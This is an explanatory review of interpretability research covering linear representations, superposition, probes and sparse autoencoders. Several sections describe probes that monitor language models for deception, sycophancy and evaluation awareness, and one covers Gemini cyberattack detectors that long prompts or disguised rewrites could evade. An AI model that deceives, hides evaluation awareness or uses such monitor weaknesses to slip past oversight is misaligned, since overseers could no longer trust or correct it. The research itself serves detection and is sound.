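# Do interpretable latent features explain neural network behaviour, and can learned feature dictionaries find them?

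## Activations, features and what an explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody specifies what each one is for. Researchers therefore look for intermediate quantities that a person could name. The most common candidate is the feature, a property of the input that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this looks like a test". Such features are called latent, or hidden, because they are not defined in the code and need not correspond to any single number inside the network.

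### Activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation. A language model produces an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and in large models each activation has thousands of entries. An activation with d entries is also a point in a d-dimensional space, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from this picture. A direction in the space is a fixed pattern of change across all d entries. A neuron is a single entry, so it corresponds to the direction along that entry's axis.

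The idea that directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. In 2013 researchers noticed that the difference between the embeddings for "man" and "woman" roughly matches the difference between those for "king" and "queen", as if gender had its own direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such regularities may not hold widely. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in early tests but under 30% in a larger benchmark.

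The linear representation hypothesis extends the observation to the inner layers of networks. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

f(x) = z1(x)a1 + z2(x)a2 + ... + zM(x)aM

Here x is the input and f(x) is its activation. Each a is a fixed direction, and each z(x) is the strength of one feature on this input. If z1 measures how much a text is about cats, then a1 is the direction that represents this information in the network. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would have nonzero strengths for tennis, each player, an event in England, a decisive victory and a few more properties. Nearly all the other strengths would be zero. This sparsity matters because M, the number of features, may be far larger than d.

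Deciding whether a text describes a decisive victory may take a great deal of nonlinear computation. Only the final step, in which the network adds the answer to the activation as a multiple of a fixed direction, has to be linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this format suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a later layer can detect a direction with a weighted sum alone. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of the kind above. A layer can have this property without linear accessibility, which means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries gives back the strength of each feature.

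### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The simplest arrangement would give every feature its own neuron. Some networks come close in places. Elhage and colleagues point to curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, but they found such single-feature neurons rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, although some recent work finds neurons easier to interpret than is commonly assumed.

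Superposition is the leading explanation. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is large it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference. A reading along one feature's direction also picks up a trace of every overlapping feature that is active. Sparsity limits this interference, because two overlapping features are seldom active on the same input.

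*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which a layer with one dimension must represent two features, f1 and f2. Each feature is 1 with a small probability p, independently of the other, and 0 otherwise. The layer's single value is h = f1 − f2. If only the first feature is active, h is 1, and if only the second is active, h is −1. If neither is active, h is 0, and it is also 0 if both are active, because they cancel.

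Now add a ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU(h) returns f1 and ReLU(−h) returns f2, and both answers are right unless the two features are active together, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues score a decoder by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The mean squared error here is p² and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

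R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

For features active on one input in a hundred, this is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as features become rarer.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. The best one for the first feature is p + h/2. It returns roughly one half instead of 1 when only the first feature is active, and roughly minus one half instead of 0 when only the second is active. No linear function of h can return 1 at h = 1 and 0 at both h = 0 and h = −1. R² is exactly 1/2 for every p, because as the features become rarer, the inputs that mislead the decoder become rare at the same rate as the inputs it has to detect. A researcher who tested this layer with a linear classifier would get a mediocre score for two features that the next ReLU could recover almost perfectly.

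Networks can learn this arrangement in training, without anyone building it in. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, at first in opposed pairs like f1 and f2 above.

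In large language models, by contrast, nobody knows the true features in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, do not settle the question because they can also occur without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features at right angles, one along each neuron's axis. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the features remain at right angles, so they are not in superposition. Whether the cause is superposition or rotation, a researcher who inspects neurons one at a time is looking along the wrong axes, which is the practical reason for studying directions.

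### A ladder of claims

"The network has a feature for French" can mean several things that need different evidence. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim, which the table restates in plain words.

| Level | What the claim says |
|---|---|
| 1. Presence | Some decoder predicts the property from the activation better than a guess made without the activation. |
| 2. Readability | A decoder of a stated kind, for example a linear one, recovers the property to a stated accuracy. |
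| 3. Identification | The researcher has found the network's own direction for the feature, up to order, sign and scale. |
| 4. Substitution | The network behaves as before when a reconstruction built from the features replaces the activation. |
| 5. Causal use | Removing or strengthening the feature changes behaviour, and does so by the claimed route. |
| 6. Faithful explanation | An account in terms of features predicts the effects of changes that nobody used to build the account. |

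*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a probe, a small classifier trained to read a named property from activations, finds a direction that the network does not use. Let y be 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a layer writes y twice, so that its activation is (y, y). The probe learns to use the first number and is right every time, which establishes that the property is present and readable. But if the later layers use only the second number, setting the first to zero changes nothing in the output, so the direction the probe found has no causal role. This null result does not show that the network has no use for the property, because the network still depends on y in the second number.

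Trained language models also do not always use information that can be read from their activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a linear classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, that separated hazardous from benign clinical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. This means that, given one case of each kind, the classifier scored the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The model's written answers identified 45.1% of the hazardous cases. The difference between these figures means little because one measures ranking and the other measures detection, but the information was clearly present in the activations, and the answers often failed to reflect it.

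Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, intervened on features instead of comparing scores. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively, and broke the direction of a truthfulness probe into smaller candidate features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the True/False answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the shared features still flipped more answers than the probe-only features, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features also had some effect.

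A level does not always presuppose the ones below it. Barez and colleagues cite a direction that switches a chat model's refusals on and off. This is good evidence that the direction has a causal influence on refusal, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and forms, so the direction may not be the only one or everything the model uses.

### Two separate questions

Interpretable features could explain a network's behaviour even if learned dictionaries, as a method, failed to find them. The usual way to learn a dictionary is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a dictionary feature, and it may or may not match a feature that the network being studied uses.

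A poor dictionary therefore doesn't settle whether interpretable features explain the network's behaviour. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a search may miss a real internal variable because the researcher picked the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity setting or dataset. The variable could still drive behaviour, and a different tool could find it. A successful dictionary doesn't settle the question either, because its directions can rebuild activations accurately and have tidy labels while the network's later layers compute with something else.

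### Why the strong hypothesis could be wrong

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form holds that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because a network could have any number of linear features and still do other things too. Much work on dictionaries also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If the strong form and this assumption were both true, a long enough catalogue of labelled directions would completely describe the network.

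Some known representations do not fit the hypothesis that each feature has one direction. Lee and colleagues list several examples. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, and numbers in addition problems along a spiral. A defender of this hypothesis can respond by choosing different features, which is sometimes right. For example, in a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but they identified which pieces belonged to the player about to move with 99% accuracy. However, if defenders can always choose different features, no evidence can count against the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, so that it can be proved wrong.

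Smith's main objection is more fundamental than the geometric one and uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. An explicit representation is a part of the system that stands for something, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price. Tacit knowledge is a disposition of the whole system to behave in a certain way, with no part standing for the thing known. A chess player who knows how a knight moves might look up an inner statement of the rule, but something then has to apply that statement. If applying it takes another inner statement, the regress never ends, so at some point the system must simply act correctly. Similarly, animals pursue reproductive success through many separate behaviours and need no inner representation of that goal.

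Smith's most vivid example of tacit computation is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. It may choose one move over another because a search through long sequences of future moves found better results for that move, in which case no single internal quantity contains the reason. However, programmers wrote that search around the network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The example proves that tacit computation is possible, but not how much of a language model's behaviour works that way.

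The assumption that each direction has one understandable meaning also has problems. A computation may need a counter that tracks how many times a step has run, and readers cannot make sense of that variable from example texts unless they already understand the procedure. A label can also leave the mechanism unexplained. Saying that a network recognises Arabic with an "Arabic feature" identifies where the network represents the answer, but the feature might respond to the alphabet alone or to grammar as well, and those are very different mechanisms. Listing more features does not always improve understanding either. If a network represents three colours and three shapes with six features, a dictionary with spare capacity may list nine combinations, such as "red circle", and hide the simpler scheme.

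Researchers can still find a particular feature and show that it matters, and Smith expects such searches to remain useful. The argument applies to the more ambitious plan of listing every feature of a model, checking each one and declaring the model safe, because the list would omit any tendency that the network carries only tacitly.

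## Probes that test for a property named in advance

The simplest way to look for a particular feature is to name it in advance and test for it with a probe, a classifier trained on the network's activations. A researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the activations on both, and fits the probe to tell the two groups apart. Most probes are linear, so each consists of one direction in activation space and a threshold along it.

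### From labelled examples to a score

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. For deception, they took 306 true facts and presented each one twice, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each fact so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe received activations only from the fact itself, whose wording is identical in both versions, because a probe with access to the instruction could have just detected the word "deceptive".

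The researcher also has to choose a layer and a way to combine the activations of different tokens. Bajwa and Poesio scored all 32 layers by cross-validation, testing on each part of the training data in turn after training on the rest, and chose layer 12. They compared probes that use only the last token, probes that average over all tokens, and probes that learn how much weight to give each token.

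There are two common ways to find the direction. The first subtracts the average activation of the examples without the property from the average of those with it:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation h is θ·h, the sum of the products of matching entries. The second way is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights.

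Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose a layer has two entries and its activation is (y + n, n), where y is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not, and n is an irrelevant quantity, such as text length, that is either 0 or 2. The positive examples, which have the property, are then (1, 0) and (3, 2), and the negative ones are (0, 0) and (2, 2). The class averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (1, 0). Along this direction the positive examples score 1 and 3 and the negative ones 0 and 2. The positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression can instead give w = (4, −4) and b = −2. Every positive example then gets a probability of 0.88 and every negative one 0.12, so the AUROC is 1.

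The second entry has the same average in both classes and carries no information about the property on its own. It still gets a large weight, because subtracting it cancels the irrelevant part of the first entry. For this reason Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used class means rather than probe weights to find directions for changing a model's behaviour. Similarly, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high stakes in new kinds of data, but adding the difference of means to the activations had more effect on the model's answer when it was asked whether a conversation had the property. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, possibly because the replies differed only in their last words and averaging over tokens diluted the difference.

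The last step is to test the probe on examples that were not used to train it. Related examples have to go together in either the training set or the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from one question together, and Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, did the same with all code from one software project. Otherwise a probe could score well by detecting which question or project an example came from.

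### Random labels and simple baselines

Early probing studies took high accuracy on grammatical tasks as evidence that language models represent grammar. The standard objection was that an activation may preserve almost everything about the input, so a flexible enough classifier can work out the property by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this objection in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* with a measure called selectivity. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control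 task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, is therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, which could have memorised most of what it appeared to extract from the representations. Selectivity also changes which ELMo layer looks better. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective by 5.4 points. The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

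Control tasks also drew criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random tag never changes, so the control task rewards pure memorisation and looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a randomly initialised one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so it does not cleanly measure how much the probe can memorise.

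Testing with random labels also cannot show whether a probe is detecting some other property that correlates with the real labels. Current work mostly uses linear probes, which limits memorisation, and adds checks for particular shortcuts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested probes that distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, and replaced the trained direction with random ones. The random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 in all six models, while the trained ones reached 0.7 or more. This rules out that almost any direction would separate the test data, but the trained direction could still depend on a difference in style.

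Comparing a probe with a baseline that does not use activations is a harder test. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used probes to predict how sensitive language models are to shortcuts in physics problems. Two of its probes scored 0.704 and 0.705, no better than a combination of nine simple features that did not use activations, which scored 0.705. In Llama, the best layer was the embedding layer, before the network had processed anything, so the probe was probably picking up the choice of words. The probe for lies in *Rift* (2026) may have learned to recognise a template. It was trained on facts from one domain, such as geography, and scored a perfect 1.000 on science and history, but the honest and dishonest answers followed fixed templates.

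### Readable properties and used properties

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found an extreme case in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They gave the model five examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals, and then asked it to continue. A simple classifier could identify the task, out of eight, with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the examples. They then replaced this activation with the average activation from a different task, but the model never switched to that task, whichever of the 28 layers they changed. Setting the activation to zero in a middle layer did not hurt the model's performance.

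The model had the same information in many places. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations at all the example tokens in layer 8, the model switched tasks in 96% of trials for the most favourable pair of tasks, but in only 16.7% on average across all 56 pairs. Similarly, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes could predict fairly well which animal some models would name in their next sentence, but intervening on what the probes had found changed the animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

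A single activation can also contain more than one copy of the same information, as in Jiang's example of a layer that writes the same number twice. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after removing the old probe's direction. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same effect in language models. Removing a set of directions estimated to represent which language a text is in could make the original probe fail, but a retrained probe stayed above 99.7% accuracy. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) removed directions for deception one after another and counted between 20 and nearly 100, depending on the model.

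A proper test of whether the network needs the property has to remove all of these directions. Jiang kept training probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beat chance or a limit was reached, then ran the network without them. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. On two of the tasks, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was deleted, which would normally suggest that they did not use the property. Deleting the whole set reduced their accuracy above chance by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten cases, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The method may not remove the property completely, because the property can survive in a nonlinear form, and in larger pretrained models most runs reached the limit before the probes fell to chance. In one run, the network still solved the task after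 linear probes could no longer detect the property.

Probe labels can also come from an intervention. Mehrafarin and Konstas had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step and saved the activation at each token. They then inserted each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled the activation by whether that answer was correct. Linear probes predicted this label on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen over 25 tasks. When the probes were tested on a different task of the same type, AUROC fell to 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. On tasks of another type, it fell to 0.65 and 0.62.

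The probe was thus predicting a causal effect, but although it worked across questions, it did not lead to a direction that did. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from that question's helpful and unhelpful activations. Turning the activation towards this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. Building the directions required knowing the right answers, so the result shows what the activations can do, but the method is not a practical way to answer new questions. When they averaged the directions over a task, accuracy fell back to 46%. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what a probe reads and what the model uses. The dictionary features that best matched a truth probe had only about 12% overlap with those that mattered most for the model's answer.

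### Recent results on language models

Probes can be very good detectors. In 2025, Apollo Research trained deception probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on strategic deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROC scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applied probes to individual tokens to find invented names and other entities in long texts. Linear probes scored 0.85 and 0.87 on two models, while a baseline that measures the model's uncertainty about its next token scored 0.74 and 0.71.

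Probes often score lower when the test data differ from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes scored perfectly on held-out facts and up to 0.99 on a set where, as in training, honest and deceptive examples differed only in their instructions. On a set of role-plays where the answers themselves differed, the best score was 0.71, compared with 0.96 for Apollo's probe on a model with 70 billion parameters. Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high-stakes situations scored up to 0.996 on synthetic prompts but at most 0.77 on real conversations, where earlier work with a 70-billion-parameter model had reached about 0.96. They suggest that model size explains these gaps, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because in that earlier work the same kind of probe improved only from 0.887 to 0.916 between models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

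The training data may matter more. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes in the Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 on clean data but became unreliable when the writing style changed. After training on varied styles, they scored 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles. The failure therefore came from narrow training data, and the information was still linearly encoded. Other cases remain unsolved. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to predict when a model built for this research would emit a fixed marker. Four directions taken from contrasting examples had median scores of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, although one direction scored 0.93 on a single benchmark. The best trained probe had a median of 0.66.

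*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of a failure and its repair. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included attacks, ordinary requests, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. In the long test prompts, a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of code.

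| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weights for tokens | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average in a short window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

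Averaging over the whole prompt explains the first row. If a harmful request takes up 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes about a tenth of a percent of the average, and the surrounding code determines the score. The repaired probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short passage can trigger it. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The repaired probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Kramár and colleagues report that the work informed probes now running in Gemini. Probes are attractive there because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a second language model.

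Like the probe for hazardous clinical cases, probes for insecure code can detect information that is missing from a model's answers. Wiryadi trained probes on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. On held-out functions with the same four types of flaw, the probes were right 72% to 77% of the time, while the same models were right about half the time when prompted for a yes or no answer. On 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, the probes gave the flawed function the higher score in 61% to 67% of pairs, which is better than chance but far from dependable. The models' written verdicts were the same for both functions in 72% to 97% of pairs. Their internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" were more informative, and after step-by-step reasoning the probe's advantage over these probabilities was statistically significant in only one of five models.

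### How many features linear probes can read

Even if a network stores every feature as a direction, linear probes may not be able to read them all. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features so that a linear probe can recover the strength of each one to within a given error. They assume that at most k features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and they require the probes to work for every such combination. They show that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and that on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The two bounds differ by little more than a factor of log k.

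The first bound follows from a short calculation. Give each feature a random direction of length 1, and use the same direction as its probe. The probe then returns the feature's own strength plus a contribution from every other active feature, which is at most the overlap between the two directions. If all overlaps are below ε/k, the contributions of k features add up to less than ε. Random directions meet this condition with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is

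d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

For a million features with ten active, an allowed error of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a width of about 25,800, so the layer can hold almost 40 features per dimension. Increasing the number of features to a billion raises the width only to about 36,800. With a million features, doubling the number active from 10 to 20 raises it to about 103,000. The required width therefore grows much faster with the number of features active at once than with the number stored.

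The necessary width also grows nearly as the square of k, so a better arrangement of directions would not avoid most of this requirement. A nonlinear decoder can avoid most of it by searching for the sparsest explanation of the activation. Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order k log(m/k) is then enough. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each linear probe does not give this advantage. Garg and colleagues prove that nearly the same lower bound applies when each feature is either present or absent and the probe only has to distinguish the two cases.

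For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a common size, the formula guarantees that linear probes can read a million features only if no more than three or four are active. Real text probably has more active features than that, but probes could still work, because the guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps push the score in the same direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. With nine other features active, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical error is about 3/64, or 0.05, which is far below 0.5. But features in a trained network do not have random directions, and related ones may overlap much more, so a probe could work on most inputs and fail on particular combinations of features.

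Requiring every feature to be readable is also much stronger than requiring one probe to succeed. A network could represent a few important properties along directions that overlap little with any others, while the remaining features overlap heavily. Good probes for deception or language are therefore weak evidence about the other features. A failed linear probe does not prove that the feature is absent, as the earlier case of two features in one dimension showed.

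Garg and colleagues also show that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular. The reading direction has to avoid the directions that represent other features, just as w = (4, −4) in the example above is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction along which the irrelevant quantity varies. A feature's reading and representing directions have to line up only if both vectors have lengths close to 1. A researcher who has found a good probe direction therefore cannot assume that adding it to the activations will add the feature.

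## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so its dictionary can contain features that nobody thought to look for. If the network's activations are sparse sums of feature directions, the dictionary may recover those directions, although more than one dictionary can sometimes fit the same activations.

### Encoding and decoding one activation

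Researchers first collect a model's activations. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic ran a small language model on 40 million passages of text. They recorded one layer's activations at 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many kinds of text. They then trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of these activations.

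An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x, with d entries, into a list f of m strengths, one for each dictionary feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give x̂, the reconstruction:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e contains one row of d weights for each dictionary feature, so each row works like a linear probe. The list b_e holds one constant per feature, and a negative constant makes the feature harder to activate. The columns of W_d are the feature directions. The encoder subtracts the fixed vector b_d from every activation, and the decoder adds it back. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

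L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + ... + fm)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which sets how heavily feature use is penalized. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could halve all the strengths and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the strengths any sparser.

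As a small example, suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors as its weights, and b_d is zero. If the first feature is active with strength 2 and something outside the dictionary adds 0.1 to the second entry, then x = (2, 0.1). The encoder's weighted sums are 2, 0.66 and −1.28, and ReLU sets the negative one to zero. The first feature contributes 0.56 of the 0.66 as interference, because its direction overlaps with the second.

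| Rule for the strengths | Strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, constants of 0 | 2, 0.66, 0 | (2.18, 0.63) | 0.31 |
| ReLU, constants of −0.7 | 1.3, 0, 0 | (1.3, 0) | 0.50 |
| Keep only the largest | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.01 |
| Set everything below 0.7 to zero | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.01 |

With ReLU, the constant that sets the false second feature to zero also reduces the true first one from 2 to 1.3. The first row, with two active features, has a lower total loss than the sparser second row when λ = 0.1 (0.58 versus 0.63), but a higher one when λ = 0.2 (0.85 versus 0.76).

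In a trained autoencoder, a feature's encoder weights usually differ from its direction, as expected from the earlier result that the direction used to read a feature need not match the one that represents it. Bricken and colleagues found that when features have similar directions, their encoder weights tilt away from each other, which reduces interference between the features. In a replication published with the study, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between features' encoder weights and their directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

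More powerful algorithms for finding sparse explanations exist, including the compressed sensing methods that need few dimensions. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because it can train on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the network cannot use, whereas the simple encoder computes a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, much as the network's own layers do.

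### Replacing the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty makes strengths too small even without interference. If a single feature has true strength s and the autoencoder estimates it as f, the loss (s − f)² + λf is smallest at f = s − λ/2, so the autoencoder minimizes its loss by underestimating the strength of every feature it uses. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested for this effect in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They kept the directions and the choice of active features fixed and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, these strengths were larger on average than the ones the encoder had produced.

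Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero. The third row of the table shows this rule with k = 1. With TopK, the loss is only the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. The same test found no systematic shrinkage. TopK also gave better reconstructions than ReLU for the same number of active features, and correcting the ReLU strengths removed only part of the difference.

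Another problem is that many dictionary features die during training, meaning they permanently stop activating. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's directions and added a small loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones leave out. With both measures, only 7% of features were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features.

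JumpReLU, the last row of the table, gives each feature its own threshold θ. The feature's strength is the weighted sum z if z exceeds θ, and zero otherwise. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features, known as L0, so that a strong feature is penalised no more than a weak one. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes none of the strengths, so ordinary training gets no signal about where to set the threshold. The researchers estimated this signal from activations whose weighted sums fall close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, the reconstructions were at least as good as those of TopK.

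TopK also forces every token to use the same number of features, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixes only the average number of features per token. For a batch of n activations, it keeps the n × k largest strengths across the batch. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two activations, one with feature strengths 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 and the other with 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps the two largest from each, while BatchTopK keeps the 5, 4 and 3 from the first and the 1 from the second. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this rule, so that a token's features do not depend on which other tokens are in the batch. In one trained dictionary, the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

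BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK in both models the researchers tested. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every setting, but when the reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text better with BatchTopK only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active features. BatchTopK's practical advantage is that researchers can set the number of active features in advance, whereas with JumpReLU they have to try several penalties and see how many active features each one produces.

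### Dictionary width and the loss of general features

The researcher also has to choose the dictionary's width m. Wider dictionaries rebuild activations better and contain rarer features, but they take more memory and computation. Bricken and colleagues calculate that a dictionary with 100 times as many features as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion weights. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

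Increasing the number of active features also reduces the error, but it made the features of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, harder to describe with simple patterns of words. When 512 features were active in a layer with 768 dimensions, many of them fired on a large share of all tokens, and the general trends no longer held. An infinitely wide dictionary could have the best possible error and sparsity and still explain nothing, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it could give each possible activation its own entry and rebuild it perfectly with a single active feature.

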